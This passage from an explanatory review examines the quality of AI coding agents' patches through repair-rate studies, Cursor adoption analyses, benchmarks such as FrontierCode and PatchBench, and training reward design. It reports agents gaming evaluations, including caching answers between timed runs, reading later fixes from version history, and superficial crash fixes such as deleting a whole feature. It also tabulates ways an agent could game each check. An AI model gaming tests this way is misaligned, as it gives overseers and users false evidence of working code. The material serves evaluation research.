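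The second group took about as long and wrote code of about the same quality whether or not the first developer had used AI. The analysis suggested a small improvement in Code Health when the first developer habitually used AI, but the estimate was very uncertain.

The experiment ran in late 2024, when most assistants completed lines of code or answered questions in a chat. A developer decided how to organise the solution and could reject bad suggestions, whereas the agents in SlopCodeBench made those decisions alone, several times in a row. Each solution also added only one feature, and the new developers made only one change to it. The experiment is good evidence that AI assistance under a professional's control doesn't quickly make code harder to change, but nobody seems to have repeated it with programs that agents built alone over many rounds.

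## What happens to agents' patches after real projects merge them?

In popular open-source projects, about one in 22 merged agent patches needs a visible repair within a month. Human patches may need repairs less often, but the evidence for that is weaker than it looks. Projects that adopt agents also end up with more static-analysis warnings and more complex code, partly because they produce more code.

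Experiments in which agents build on earlier code cover only a few tasks, while mistakes in a real project can stay in the code for years. People in real projects also choose which work to give an agent and whether to accept the result. Because they don't assign the work at random, comparisons with human code are hard to interpret.

### Recognising an agent's work

Much of this research uses AIDev, a dataset of pull requests that agents opened on GitHub. It contains 932,791 pull requests by OpenAI's Codex, Devin, GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code, up to 1 August 2025 (Li, Zhang and Hassan, *AIDev*, 2026). A subset of 33,596 pull requests, from 2,807 projects with more than 100 stars (GitHub users' bookmarks, a rough measure of popularity), includes reviews and code changes.

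*The Rise of AI Teammates in Software Engineering (SE) 3.0* (2025) found the pull requests for its dataset by searching for traces that the agents leave. For example, Codex's branch names begin with `codex/`, and Devin has its own GitHub account. The search misses an agent's code if a developer copies it into an ordinary branch. A pull request with an agent's trace counts entirely as the agent's work, even if a person rewrote half of it.

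Codex opened 21,799 of the 33,596 pull requests and Claude Code only 459, according to *Security in the Age of AI Teammates* (2026). The Codex data in AIDev begins in mid-May 2025, so results from that dataset mostly describe Codex's first months.

### Who repairs a merged patch?

In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) followed merged pull requests in AIDev projects with at least 500 stars. For each one, they looked for a fix merged within 30 days that changed at least one of the same files. Claude Opus 4.8 then judged whether the fix repaired a problem the first pull request had introduced. A person checked 60 of the repairs it identified and confirmed 54.

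Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% had a later fix in the same files, but only 4.5% had a direct repair. Half of the repairs came within a week. The clearest warning sign was a large number of commits before the merge. Within a project, a pull request with ten times as many commits as another had about six times the odds of needing a repair.

Over the same months, 3.7% of agents' merged pull requests and 2.3% of human ones needed a repair. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a repair were 1.62 times as high for agents' pull requests as for human ones (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39). Of the repairs to agents' code, 69.6% were opened by the agent that wrote it and 27.4% by people.

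Takerngsaksiri and colleagues consider the comparison fair because they searched for repairs to both groups' code in the same way. But the search could only find repairs in the dataset, which seems to contain only a sample of human pull requests. It has 5,044 merged human pull requests from 891 projects, fewer than six per project. In *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?*, Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh (2026) counted 220,612 closed pull requests in 489 popular Python projects over about a year, roughly 450 per project.

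A gap in the data like this could produce the whole difference. Suppose that 4% of agents' patches and 4% of people's patches need a repair, and that each group writes 80% of the repairs to its own code. Suppose also that the dataset contains every agent pull request but only a third of the human ones. The search would find 87% of the repairs to agents' code and 47% of the repairs to people's. The repair rates would appear to be 3.5% and 1.9%, a larger difference than the one in the study.

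Leaving out human pull requests would also exaggerate how often agents repair their own work. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a study by Sawada and colleagues that followed 508 agent-generated files and attributed 83.2% of the commits to people. That figure may be too high, because Codex's commits normally appear under a developer's name.

Mazloomzadeh and colleagues instead searched projects' histories for commits whose messages contain words such as "fix" or "crash", then traced the repaired lines back to the commits that had last changed them. They compared 2,275 merged agent pull requests with the same number of human ones from the same Python projects and periods. The agents' pull requests were slightly less likely to contain a commit that this method identified as the source of a bug, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of four periods.

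In an earlier test of this method, only 39% of the commits it flagged had caused a bug, and it missed a third of the commits that had. Errors on that scale can hide a real difference, so the two studies don't show whether agents' merged code breaks more often.

Both methods count only problems that somebody noticed and fixed. A login session that never expires could go unnoticed for years, and the patch that introduced it would count as a success.

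### How long do the problems last?

Static analysers can find some of the problems nobody has noticed. In *Debt Behind the AI Boom*, Liu, Widyasari and colleagues (2026) examined 302,579 commits with explicit traces of at least one of five AI tools, across 6,299 projects. They ran the analysers on each changed file before and after the commit. About 9% of the commits added at least one finding, 484,366 in total. Almost 90% of the findings were code smells, such as unused variables or code that silently ignores every error, and 4.7% concerned security.

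Liu and colleagues then looked for the same findings in the latest version of each project. Of the 464,900 they could follow, 22.7% were still there:

| Age of the finding | Findings | Still present |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3–6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6–9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Findings survived at about the same rate regardless of age, which suggests that most of those that disappear do so early. If developers were steadily cleaning up, the oldest findings should have survived least often. A finding that disappears wasn't necessarily repaired, since it also counts as gone if a developer deletes or rewrites the code around it.

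A few very large commits may also dominate the 22.7%. Commits that added findings added an average of 17.5 each. Two of the researchers checked 99 findings by hand from commits whose AI origin they had verified. The error rates they report imply that 48 of the 99 had survived. That sample may have given small commits more weight, in which case findings from a typical commit last longer than the 22.7% suggests.

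The study has no human comparison group, so it can't show whether problems in agents' code last longer than those in people's code. The AI commits removed slightly more code smells than they added (439,817 against 432,748), but the counting method favoured removals because it counted new findings only on changed lines and vanished ones wherever they had been. The commits added about 1.5 times as many security findings as they removed, though any growing project might show the same pattern, even if people wrote all its code.

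The cases vary in seriousness. In Microsoft's data-formulator, Copilot put a table name supplied by the user directly into a database query, which allows SQL injection. The code stayed in the project for several weeks. In hysteria2, Copilot passed a command to the shell, as in the contributors page, but the text of the command was fixed. It would become dangerous only if a later change let outside input into the command.

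### How much rework do they need before the merge?

Reviewers may catch some problems by asking for changes. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) compared 567 pull requests made with Claude Code to 567 that the same people made in the same projects without it. Projects merged 83.8% of the Claude Code pull requests and 91.0% of the others. Among merged pull requests, 54.9% of those made with Claude Code and 58.5% of the others needed no revision, a difference that could be due to chance. When people revised pull requests, they changed similar amounts of code in both groups.

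Nearly half of the revised agent pull requests needed bug fixes, 27.1% needed restructuring and 23.4% needed style changes. These are some of the same complaints that maintainers made about benchmark patches in METR's study.

Comparing pull requests by the same developer removes differences in skill between developers. But Watanabe and colleagues excluded 176 agent pull requests because they could not find enough human-written ones by the same developers. This may have left out the developers who rely most on the agent.

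Mazloomzadeh and colleagues also compared the complexity of agent and human pull requests and found negligible differences overall. They measured complexity by the number of commits, files, changed lines, comments and contributors, and by the time until the merge, none of which shows how complex the code itself is.

### Projects before and after Cursor

*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) measured the code of whole projects before and after they adopted Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent. The researchers found 806 GitHub projects containing Cursor configuration files and dated adoption from the first commit of such a file. They matched these with 1,380 projects that had no such files but used the same main language and had been similarly active over the previous six months.

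They then compared how the two groups changed, a design called difference-in-differences. Suppose warnings rise from 1,000 to 1,500 in projects that adopt Cursor and from 1,000 to 1,150 in similar projects that don't. Without Cursor, warnings in the first group would probably have risen to 1,150 too, so the estimated effect of Cursor is 1,500/1,150, or an increase of about 30%. This estimate is valid only if warnings would have grown at the same rate in both groups without Cursor.

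Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026), in *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, applied the same design to AIDev projects that began to receive pull requests from agents. They separated 401 projects with no earlier sign of an AI editor from 117 that had used one. The table gives the average changes after adoption, with results that are not statistically significant in brackets:

| | Cursor | Agent, no earlier AI editor | Agent after an AI editor |
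|---|---|---|---|
| Commits per month | (+3%) | +36% | (+3%) |
| Lines added per month | +29% | +77% | (−6%) |
| Static-analysis warnings | +30% | +18% | (+19%) |
| Code complexity | +42% | +35% | +43% |

Projects using Cursor added three to five times as many lines in the first month, but the gain in speed was gone after two months. Warnings and complexity stayed high.

Both quality measures are totals for the whole project, so they rise as a project gains code. He et al. used a second model to account for codebase size and other changes over time. In that model, Cursor had no significant effect on warnings, and its effect on complexity fell to 9%. They conclude that Cursor users may not produce more warnings than other developers who write code equally fast, but that their code is more complex.

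The effect on complexity therefore appears in both models, but its size is very uncertain. It is unclear why the first model's estimate is more than four times as high, since that model also adjusted for lines of code. The effect was stronger in projects where the people who edited Cursor's configuration had made at least 80% of the commits, which supports the view that Cursor caused it.

In the second model, projects also added less code in the month after complexity or warnings rose. This is some evidence that messy code slows people down, an effect the experiments with agents could hardly detect. But complexity would have had to roughly triple to cancel Cursor's initial gain in speed. He and colleagues think many developers tried Cursor enthusiastically, became frustrated and used it less.

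Agarwal and colleagues' results for projects with an earlier AI editor are less convincing because there were only 73 comparison projects and complexity was already significantly higher two months before the first agent pull request. The agent can't have caused that increase, although the earlier AI editor might have.

### Vulnerabilities, reverts and incidents

Security scans of merged code find weaknesses but rarely show whether those weaknesses caused harm. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a study by Schreiber and Tippe of 7,703 GitHub files that carried a sign of AI authorship. An analyser found at least one weakness in 12.1% of the files, and Python files had the highest rates. The 12.1% is hard to interpret without a figure for human files. Xia and Miller's comparison included human commits and found only a small difference.

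GitHub's reviewed security advisories, which are public notices about known vulnerabilities, would be a better starting point. *Agents on the Patch Path* (2026) searched the commits linked to these advisories for signs of coding agents. However, it studied who helped to *fix* the vulnerabilities, and it treats the matches only as candidates because a trace of an agent does not prove who wrote the code. A study of the harm caused by agents' code would have to trace each vulnerability back to the commit that introduced it and check whether an agent wrote that commit. There seems to be no count yet of advisories for vulnerabilities that agents introduced, or of outages caused by merged agent code.

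Studies of how long agents' code lasts come closest to measuring reverts, and they disagree. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite Rahman and Shihab, who found that developers modify agents' code less often than human code, but more often to correct it. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues cite Popescu and colleagues, who found that projects keep less of the agents' code and change it more. Neither result shows how often a project had to undo a harmful patch.

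### What can distort these comparisons

People give agents different work from what human developers do. In Watanabe and colleagues' sample, 18.8% of the merged agent pull requests changed tests, compared with 4.5% of the human ones, and agents also did more documentation and refactoring. A documentation change is very unlikely to introduce a vulnerability, so comparing all pull requests together may make agents look safer at writing production code than they are.

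Projects also differ in how much they merge. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (Barrak, Ksontini and Wehbe, 2026) covers 349,156 pull requests to files that define servers, networks and access rights. Some came from developers who had not labelled them as an agent's work but had left traces of one in the commits. Within the same project, these agent-assisted pull requests were 4 percentage points less likely to be merged than human ones. Their overall merge rate was still higher, at 87.4% compared with 78.9%, because developers used agents more in projects that merge most of what they receive.

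To reduce such differences, Barrak and colleagues paired agent and human pull requests from the same project, at most 90 days apart and of similar size where possible. They looked for wasteful settings, such as oversized servers or logs kept indefinitely, which are performance problems that functional tests would not normally reveal. Among 2,645 pairs, 10.4% of the agents' pull requests and 10.3% of the human ones introduced such a setting. The confidence interval for the agents' odds runs from 17% lower to 25% higher than the human odds.

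Studies of merged code can also miss problems because they leave out the patches that maintainers rejected. In AIDev, projects merged 76.8% of the closed agent pull requests, according to *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026). But rejection is a poor measure of quality. For *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (2026), Mazloomzadeh and colleagues inspected 717 cases by hand and attributed only 35.7% of the rejections to the agent's failure to do the task correctly.

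Agents' patches may also get less independent review. In *Let's Make Every Pull Request Meaningful* (2026), the same account submitted and merged 77.5% of the merged agent pull requests, compared with 57.6% of the merged human ones. If agents' patches do need more repairs, lighter review could be part of the reason.

Some of the code that seems human-written comes from agents. Barrak and colleagues found that automated accounts such as dependency updaters had opened about a third of the pull requests that seemed human. Of the rest, 12.3% contained traces of an AI agent, and that share grew during the study.

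As in Xia and Miller's comparison, counting agents' work as human can hide part of the difference between the groups. At face value, the repair rates are 3.68% for agents and 2.34% for humans, a ratio of 1.57. If 12.3% of the human group were agents' work with the agents' repair rate, the true human rate would be 2.15% and the ratio 1.71. If the hidden share were 40%, the ratio would be about 2.5. Nobody knows the hidden share, because code that a developer pastes in from an agent may leave no trace.

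## How can an evaluation score more than test results?

After a patch passes its tests, an evaluation can also check it for security, performance and maintainability problems and include the results in the score. These checks take minutes or hours, whereas studies of merged code have to wait for problems to surface. But each check catches only some problems, and a score that combines several checks is harder to interpret.

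### What each check can catch

The patch for the contributors page let visitors run shell commands, slowed down on large projects and duplicated an existing helper. The available checks would deal with it differently:

| Check | Problems it would catch | Cost | Typical error | How an agent could game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security test | The shell command, if the test enters a malicious date | An expert writes attacks for each task | Misses attacks that nobody wrote | Block only the expected attack |
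| Timed workload | The slow list, if the input is large enough | A realistic input and a quiet machine | Timings vary between runs | Store answers from earlier runs |
| Analyser comparison | The shell command, and perhaps the duplicate | Very little | False alarms, many of them from moved code | Write the same flaw in a form the tool doesn't recognise |
| Scope limit | None of the three | Very little | Rejects good fixes that need more changes | Squeeze a bad change into few lines |
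| Human review | Possibly all three | Expert time for every patch | Reviewers disagree | Make the code look tidy |
| Rubric graded by a model | Whatever the rubric's author listed | Many hours per task, then little per patch | The model misjudges the code | Satisfy the wording and miss the purpose |

Most of the work in a security test, a timed workload or a rubric is in writing it. After an expert has done that, grading each patch takes little effort, which suits a benchmark that many companies will run on many models. Human review takes about the same effort for every patch, however many there are. Analysers take little effort to set up and run, but somebody has to inspect their findings before the counts mean much.

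Agents have already used some of the tricks in the last column, such as saving answers between timed runs in SWE-fficiency. An agent can defeat almost any of these checks if it can look up a good human fix. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*, the benchmark's original setup for SWE-agent reset the project to its old state but left its full version history in place, where an agent could find later changes. The center's version hides the history until grading begins and blocks access to GitHub.

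### How FrontierCode grades a patch

The most ambitious attempt to combine these checks is FrontierCode, a benchmark from Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes the first version, which has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects. More than 20 of the projects' maintainers wrote the tasks, spending over 40 hours on each task and at least 6,000 hours in total.

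The agent receives a short task description and the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style. It has to work out the rest from the code, as a human contributor would. For each task, the maintainer writes a rubric, and each criterion in it uses one of these methods:

- **Hidden tests** check the requested behaviour.
- **Commands** build the project or run its existing checks, and have to finish without an error.
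- **Reversed tests** run the agent's own tests on the unfixed code, where they have to fail.
- **Adapted tests** are reference tests that a language model has adjusted to fit the agent's solution.
- **Scope limits** restrict which files a patch may change, how many lines it may add, or which part of a file it may touch.
- **Model review** has a language model grade the patch against a written instruction. The patch needs a minimum score.

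The reversed tests catch agents whose tests would pass whatever the code did. When Qi and colleagues reran merged speed-ups, the accompanying tests often passed even without the improvement. But a test can fail on the old code for a trivial reason. If an agent's test for the contributors page calls the new `tidy` function, it will fail on the old code because `tidy` doesn't exist there, even if the test checks nothing useful.

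Adapted tests address the opposite problem, which is that some tests reject good work, like the pylint test that required a function named `get_annotation`. Cognition's tool, mutagent, has a language model change such names in the tests or in the agent's code until the two match, and then the tests run as usual. The risk is that the language model also repairs or hides a real mistake in the process.

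Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero; otherwise, its score is the total weight of all the criteria it meets. Blockers can cover performance or scope as well as correct output, while criteria for style and readability usually only add to the score.

Before a task enters the benchmark, its author has to test the rubric. The author first tries to pass with a wrong or incomplete solution, as a lazy or dishonest programmer might, then writes a valid solution that differs from the reference and checks that it passes. Devin also looks for ways to cheat. Finally, the author writes four solutions of different quality to see whether their scores spread across the range from 0 to 100%. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result.

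### A worked example

Suppose a maintainer writes the following rubric, with invented weights, for the contributors page. Patch A is the one from the beginning and includes a reasonable test. Patch B calls git safely but keeps the slow list and the duplicate helper. Patch C avoids all three problems, but its test also passes on the old code.

| Criterion | Weight | Patch A | Patch B | Patch C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
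| Hidden tests pass (blocker) | 30 | yes | yes | yes |
| Existing tests pass (blocker) | 20 | yes | yes | yes |
| A malicious date runs no command (blocker) | 20 | **no** | yes | yes |
| The agent's own test fails on the old code | 10 | yes | yes | no |
| The patch reuses `clean_email` | 10 | no | no | yes |
| 100,000 addresses take under a second | 10 | no | no | yes |
| Weight of criteria met | 100 | 60 | 80 | 90 |
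| **Score** | | **0** | **80** | **90** |

Patch A meets criteria worth 60 points but gets the same score as a patch that does nothing. If the maintainer had made the security criterion an ordinary one, Patch A would have scored 60. Patch B scores 80 despite two hidden regressions, because this maintainer did not consider them reasons to refuse the patch.

An agent that produced these three patches would have an average score of about 57% and a pass rate of 67%, since two of the three cleared the blockers. The average score can't exceed the pass rate, because a failing patch scores zero and a passing one scores at most 100%. A score of 49% therefore means that at least 49% of the attempts cleared every blocker, and the actual share could be much higher if the passing patches lost points on style.

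The example also works only if the maintainer thought of a malicious date. Lu and colleagues say that FrontierCode measures behaviour, regressions in existing code, build and style checks, tests, scope and code quality. They do not list security as a separate area, and they mention performance only as something a blocker may cover. A reviewing model might flag the shell command while grading code quality, but a rubric is most reliable for problems that its author expected.

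### Three versions and their scores

Cognition has published three versions of the benchmark in 2026, and their scores are not interchangeable:

| Version | Tasks | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50 hardest ("Diamond") | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% |
| 1.0 | 100 hardest ("Main") | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.3% |
| 1.0 | all 150 ("Extended") | June | Claude Opus 4.8 | 51.8% |
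| 1.1 | 100 hardest ("Main") | October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% |
| 2.0 | new set | October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% |
| 2.0 | new set | November | Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% |

Each score is the average of five attempts per task, at whichever level of reasoning effort suited the model best. The 13.4% became the headline figure for version 1.0, but it covers only the hardest third of the tasks. Because each larger set of tasks includes the harder ones, the three scores imply that Opus 4.8 scored about 55% on the middle 50 tasks and 87% on the easiest 50. The same calculation for Kimi K2.6, the best open model at the time, gives 4% on the hardest 50, 28% on the middle 50 and 79% on the easiest 50. The two models were fairly close on the easiest tasks and far apart on the others.

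The rise from 13.4% in June to 49.1% in November therefore doesn't show that agents became almost four times as good. The closest thing to a fair comparison is between the scores on the 100 hardest tasks, 34.3% for Opus 4.8 and 54.6% for Opus 5.5. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the revised benchmark gives zero to any run in which the agent consulted online sources containing the solution. This rule can only lower scores, so agents probably improved substantially between June and October, unless other changes in the revision made the tasks easier.

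Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026) describes an evaluation that is deliberately harder than version 1.1. Its tasks come from 55% more projects and include security patches and performance optimisations. The average reference solution changes 67% more files and 89% more lines. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the model that reached 49.1%.

The new tasks also have 43% more blockers, which would lower scores even if no single requirement were stricter. If an agent meets each blocker 90% of the time, independently of the others, it meets all of them in 48% of attempts at a task with seven blockers and 35% of attempts at a task with ten.

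Version 2.0 also has criteria for what Cognition calls thoroughness. If a task describes a bug in one part of the program and the same bug exists in a neighbouring part, a thorough agent should fix both. These criteria catch patches that fix only the reported case, but they conflict with the scope limits, which penalise changes the task didn't need. An agent has to guess which the maintainer would prefer, while a human contributor with the same problem can ask.

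A benchmark can add security tasks without checking ordinary tasks for security. A task to repair a vulnerability gives the agent a reason to consider attackers, but hidden regressions mostly arise when the agent is working on something else.

### Can outsiders trust the scores?

Cognition keeps FrontierCode's tasks private so that models can't train on them, and offers to run the evaluation for companies that build models. Keeping the tasks private is a sensible precaution after the contamination of SWE-bench Verified. But OpenAI found the defective tests in that benchmark only because it could read them, and independent researchers can't audit FrontierCode the same way.

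Reference solutions do contain mistakes. While preparing version 2.0, Cognition often found edge cases that merged changes had overlooked, and an automated audit discovered a vulnerability in one merged change. The reference solution now differs from the merged change in 80% of tasks, up from 60% in version 1.0. These differences may also protect the benchmark from memorisation, since the merged change an agent remembers may no longer meet the criteria.

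Privacy also makes one of Cognition's main claims hard to check. Lu and colleagues report that FrontierCode has an 81% lower false positive rate than SWE-Bench Pro, where a false positive is a wrong solution that the benchmark accepts. Elsewhere they use the same figure for a different claim, which covers all misclassifications, including good solutions that a benchmark rejects, and compares FrontierCode with "other leading benchmarks". The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) describes the 81% figure as the benchmark's real selling point, if it holds up.

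Cognition also has a commercial interest in the results, because it sells a coding agent and trains its own models. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) advertised one of those models with its score of 50.0% on FrontierCode 1.1. Cognition later compared eight models' scores on versions 1.1 and 2.0. SWE-2 ranked third of the eight on version 1.1 but sixth on version 2.0, with a score of 23.9%.

Such a fall could mean that Cognition had tuned its model to the older tasks, but a comparison with Kimi K3, the model from which Cognition trained SWE-2, suggests otherwise:

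| Benchmark | Kimi K3 | SWE-2 | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierCode 1.1 | 44.2% | 50.0% | 5.8 |
| FrontierCode 2.0 | 17.7% | 23.9% | 6.2 |
| DeepSWE 1.1 | 68.5% | 73.0% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 88.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | 21.5% | 27.3% | 5.8 |

Cognition's training raised scores about as much on other organisations' benchmarks as on its own, and the gain remained after the change to version 2.0. Kimi K3's score fell as steeply as SWE-2's, so SWE-2 probably inherited its weakness on larger tasks from Kimi K3. The figures come from Cognition, but a company trying to flatter its model would be unlikely to publish the drop. They don't rule out a subtler bias, in which Cognition's researchers prefer the same kind of code in their benchmark and in their training.

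### One maintainer's idea of a blocker

Lu and colleagues acknowledge that designing a rubric is inherently subjective, and one of their examples shows how much can depend on it. The task comes from a C++ project called jsonschema. The agent has to add a function, `LOG_WARNING()`, that prints warnings to the error stream, and use it wherever the program prints a warning. For warnings several lines long, Claude Opus 4.8 consistently used the new function for the first line and wrote the others directly to the error stream:

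```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "first line of the warning\n";
std::cerr << "second line of the warning\n";
```

The user sees the same text as if every line had gone through `LOG_WARNING()`. But if a developer later changes that function to write to a file, only the first line of each warning will go to the file, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the patch scores zero.

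The objection to the code is sound, and no ordinary test would have caught the problem. FrontierCode gives the patch a zero, the same score as a patch that doesn't compile. Whether that is justified depends on what the score is meant to measure. A maintainer who wants to merge patches without editing them would have to send this one back, but one who is happy to leave a comment and wait a few minutes would consider it nearly finished, as METR's reviewers did with most of the human patches they rejected.

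Writing the criteria in advance, instead of asking for a verdict on each patch, holds every model to the same requirements, so a reviewer's mood can't give one an advantage. The criteria still reflect the maintainer's taste, though, and another maintainer of the same project might have chosen different blockers. Two maintainers could independently write rubrics for the same task. Grading the same patches with both rubrics would show how much the scores depend on the author.

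### How reliable is a model as a grader?

A grading model can be wrong even if the rubric is right. Lu and colleagues limit this risk by using ordinary tests wherever a program can settle the question and leaving only readability, idiom and design to a model. The four trial solutions show whether the grades come out in a sensible order. But Lu and colleagues don't report how often the grading model agrees with the maintainers on agents' patches, which readers would need to know to judge the grades.

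Results from related tasks suggest that models do better with narrow questions. In a study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.8 was usually right when it said that a later change repaired an earlier one. The models tested at ETH Zurich found most of their own errors when asked about bugs. But neither result measures both missed problems and false alarms.

A good reason to prefer detailed rubrics is that readers are more likely to agree on specific criteria. Two careful readers would almost always agree on whether a patch calls `clean_email` instead of copying it, but even maintainers differ on whether code is maintainable, so a model can't agree with all of them.

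Each added blocker makes it more likely that a grading error will reject a good patch. Suppose a model judges four of a task's blockers and wrongly fails a good patch on each one 5% of the time. If the errors are independent, a flawless patch will pass all four only 81% of the time (0.95⁴), so the best achievable score may be well below 100%. A patch that violates one blocker will be accepted only about 5% of the time if the model misses violations at the same rate.

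To deal with this problem, METR had its reviewers grade human patches as well, and they accepted only 68%. Cognition could do the same for FrontierCode by giving the tasks to developers who haven't seen the rubrics. Its researchers solved some of the tasks to check that the instructions and grading were fair, but Lu and colleagues published no human score from this. Without one, it is unclear how much of the gap between 49% and 100% the agents could close.

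If the grading errors affect all models equally, the ranking will still be right. But a grader that scores the style of one company's models higher would distort the ranking as well as the scores, and repeating each task five times wouldn't help, because the grader would make the same mistake every time.

### When a fix only has to stop one crash

An evaluation can check patches more strictly without using a rubric. *PATCHBENCH* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on repairing known memory errors in C and C++ programs, and replaced a single test with automatic checks on many inputs.

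An older benchmark, SEC-bench, gives the agent an input that crashes a program and accepts a patch if the input no longer crashes it. OpenAI's Codex agent with GPT-5.6 Sol passed 97.3% of its 300 tasks. In 92 of them, the developers had fixed the error outside the functions that were active when the program crashed. The agent still edited those functions in 64% of these cases, which suggests that it was often stopping the crash without fixing its cause.

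One such case comes from mruby, a small version of the programming language Ruby. When a Ruby program passes 15 or more arguments to a function, mruby's compiler should pack them into an array. In one situation it miscounted and left them loose, so when mruby ran the program, it treated the first argument as an array and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the count. The agent instead added a check that the first argument was an array, which stopped the reported crash. But similar calls still crashed in other places, and if the first argument happened to be an array, mruby used its contents as the whole argument list and silently computed the wrong result.

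Shen and colleagues built 213 new tasks from vulnerabilities whose fix lies away from the crash. They moved each one into a newer version of its project and rewrote the surrounding code, so that an agent couldn't simply repeat a fix it remembered. They also wrote or corrected every reference patch by hand. A program then generated further inputs for each task, and they sorted these into two groups:

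- Inputs that crash the vulnerable program but not the one with the reference patch. After the agent's patch, none of them may cause a memory error.
- Inputs that cause no error in either program. After the agent's patch, these have to produce the same output as with the reference patch, again without a memory error.

The patched program also has to pass the project's unit tests. These are some of the results:

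| Agent | Stops the original crash | Stops all the crashes | Preserves normal behaviour | Passes everything |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 97.2% | 81.7% | 70.9% | 59.2% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 4.8 | 97.7% | 75.6% | 68.1% | 56.8% |
| OpenHands, Gemini 3.5 Flash | 77.9% | 61.0% | 64.8% | 44.1% |
| OpenHands, GPT-5 | 96.2% | 70.0% | 56.8% | 42.3% |

Codex stopped the original crash in 207 tasks, but only 126 of those patches passed every check. Among the other 81 patches, 33 still crashed on a related input, and 48 stopped every crash but changed the program's normal behaviour. One agent's patch for the network analysis library nDPI prevented an overflow by deleting the whole feature in which it occurred.

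The original crash check was also misleading about which agents were better. GPT-5 led Gemini 3.5 Flash by 18 points on that check but solved four fewer tasks under the full checks, which is practically a tie.

The 97.3% and the 59.2% come from different tasks, so the stricter checks don't explain the whole difference. Shen and colleagues chose vulnerabilities for which a superficial fix was especially likely, so the drop would probably be smaller on a typical mix. Comparing 97.2% with 59.2% is fair because both figures cover the same patches, but the result applies only to vulnerabilities of this kind.

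Their evidence about memorisation is weaker. They counted a patch as memorised if it closely resembled the developers' fix. By that measure, 25% of agents' patches on SEC-bench were memorised, compared with 11% when the same models worked without an agent program. They suspect that agent programs help models recall the fix by showing them more of the code. But an agent that can explore the project and test its work is also more likely to find the right fix, and two correct fixes for a missing bounds check often look almost the same.

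The stricter checks seem to reject few good patches. Shen and colleagues inspected the 18 Codex patches that failed only because of a difference in output, and judged all of them wrong. But 7.1% of the Codex patches that the checks accepted left part of the underlying error unfixed, so the checks are still too lenient in places. Adjusting for this would lower Codex's result from 59% to about 55%.

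This approach is much cheaper than human review, since generating the extra inputs took about 20 minutes of computer time per task. But it relies on a reference patch to define the correct output, and a company using an agent on a new bug doesn't have one. Shen and colleagues suggest comparing the patched program with the vulnerable one instead, although this would also flag changes that a correct fix is supposed to make. The method works best for errors that a program can recognise, such as a bad memory access, and wouldn't detect a login session that never expires.

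### One score or several?

FrontierCode combines its criteria into one score, while Shen and colleagues publish a result for each kind of check as well as the total. A single score makes agents easier to rank, and blockers prevent an agent from making up for a vulnerability with good formatting. But a single score doesn't show why patches fail. Two models could both score 45%, one because half of its patches don't work and the other because its patches work but ignore the project's conventions. METR found differences of this kind between GPT-5 and the Claude models.

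A single score can also hide rare but serious damage. Suppose an agent adds a vulnerability in one of every 200 ordinary bug fixes, roughly the rate Sajadi and colleagues found for OpenHands. Even if the benchmark detects every case and scores it zero, the average falls by at most half a percentage point. Readers would probably miss so small a drop, but a company that merges 10,000 such patches a year would add about 50 vulnerabilities to its code.

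Separate scores avoid these problems but don't show whether the same patches do well on everything. Codex stopped all the crashes in 81.7% of the PatchBench tasks and preserved normal behaviour in 70.9%. From those two figures alone, the share of patches that did both could be from 52.6% to 70.9%. Calculating the actual share, 59.2%, requires results for each patch.

Separate scores also let readers decide how much each property matters, which is often useful. A bank has little reason to use the same weights as a student writing a script to use for one afternoon. If a benchmark published the result of every check for every patch, both could calculate the score they needed. A benchmark can do this without revealing its tasks by reporting that a patch failed a security blocker but not what the blocker was.

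## How could training reward more than passing tests?

Training can reward speed, security or maintainability as well as passing tests, but the results depend heavily on how researchers combine these rewards. In the most thorough experiment, one reward design made a model's programs much faster with almost no loss of correctness, while another reduced the number of correct solutions by about a quarter. Security gains have been small so far, and the evidence that maintainability improves comes from other models' judgments.

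### Why a vulnerable patch can earn full reward

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts the same task several times and receives a number, the reward, for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model to make attempts like those with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward for a coding agent is 1 if its patch passes every test and 0 if it doesn't.

A common method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), compares each attempt with the others at the same task by calculating its advantage:

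advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

Training makes an attempt with a positive advantage more likely and one with a negative advantage less likely. Suppose an agent attempts the contributors page four times. One patch fails the tests and three pass, but one of those three lets visitors run shell commands. The table shows what happens with the usual reward, and with a penalty of 0.5 for the vulnerability:

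| Attempt | Reward | Advantage | Reward with penalty | Advantage with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fails the tests | 0 | −1.73 | 0 | −1.51 |
| Passes, vulnerable | 1 | 0.58 | 0.5 | −0.30 |
| Passes, clean | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.90 |
| Passes, clean | 1 | 0.58 | 1 | 0.90 |

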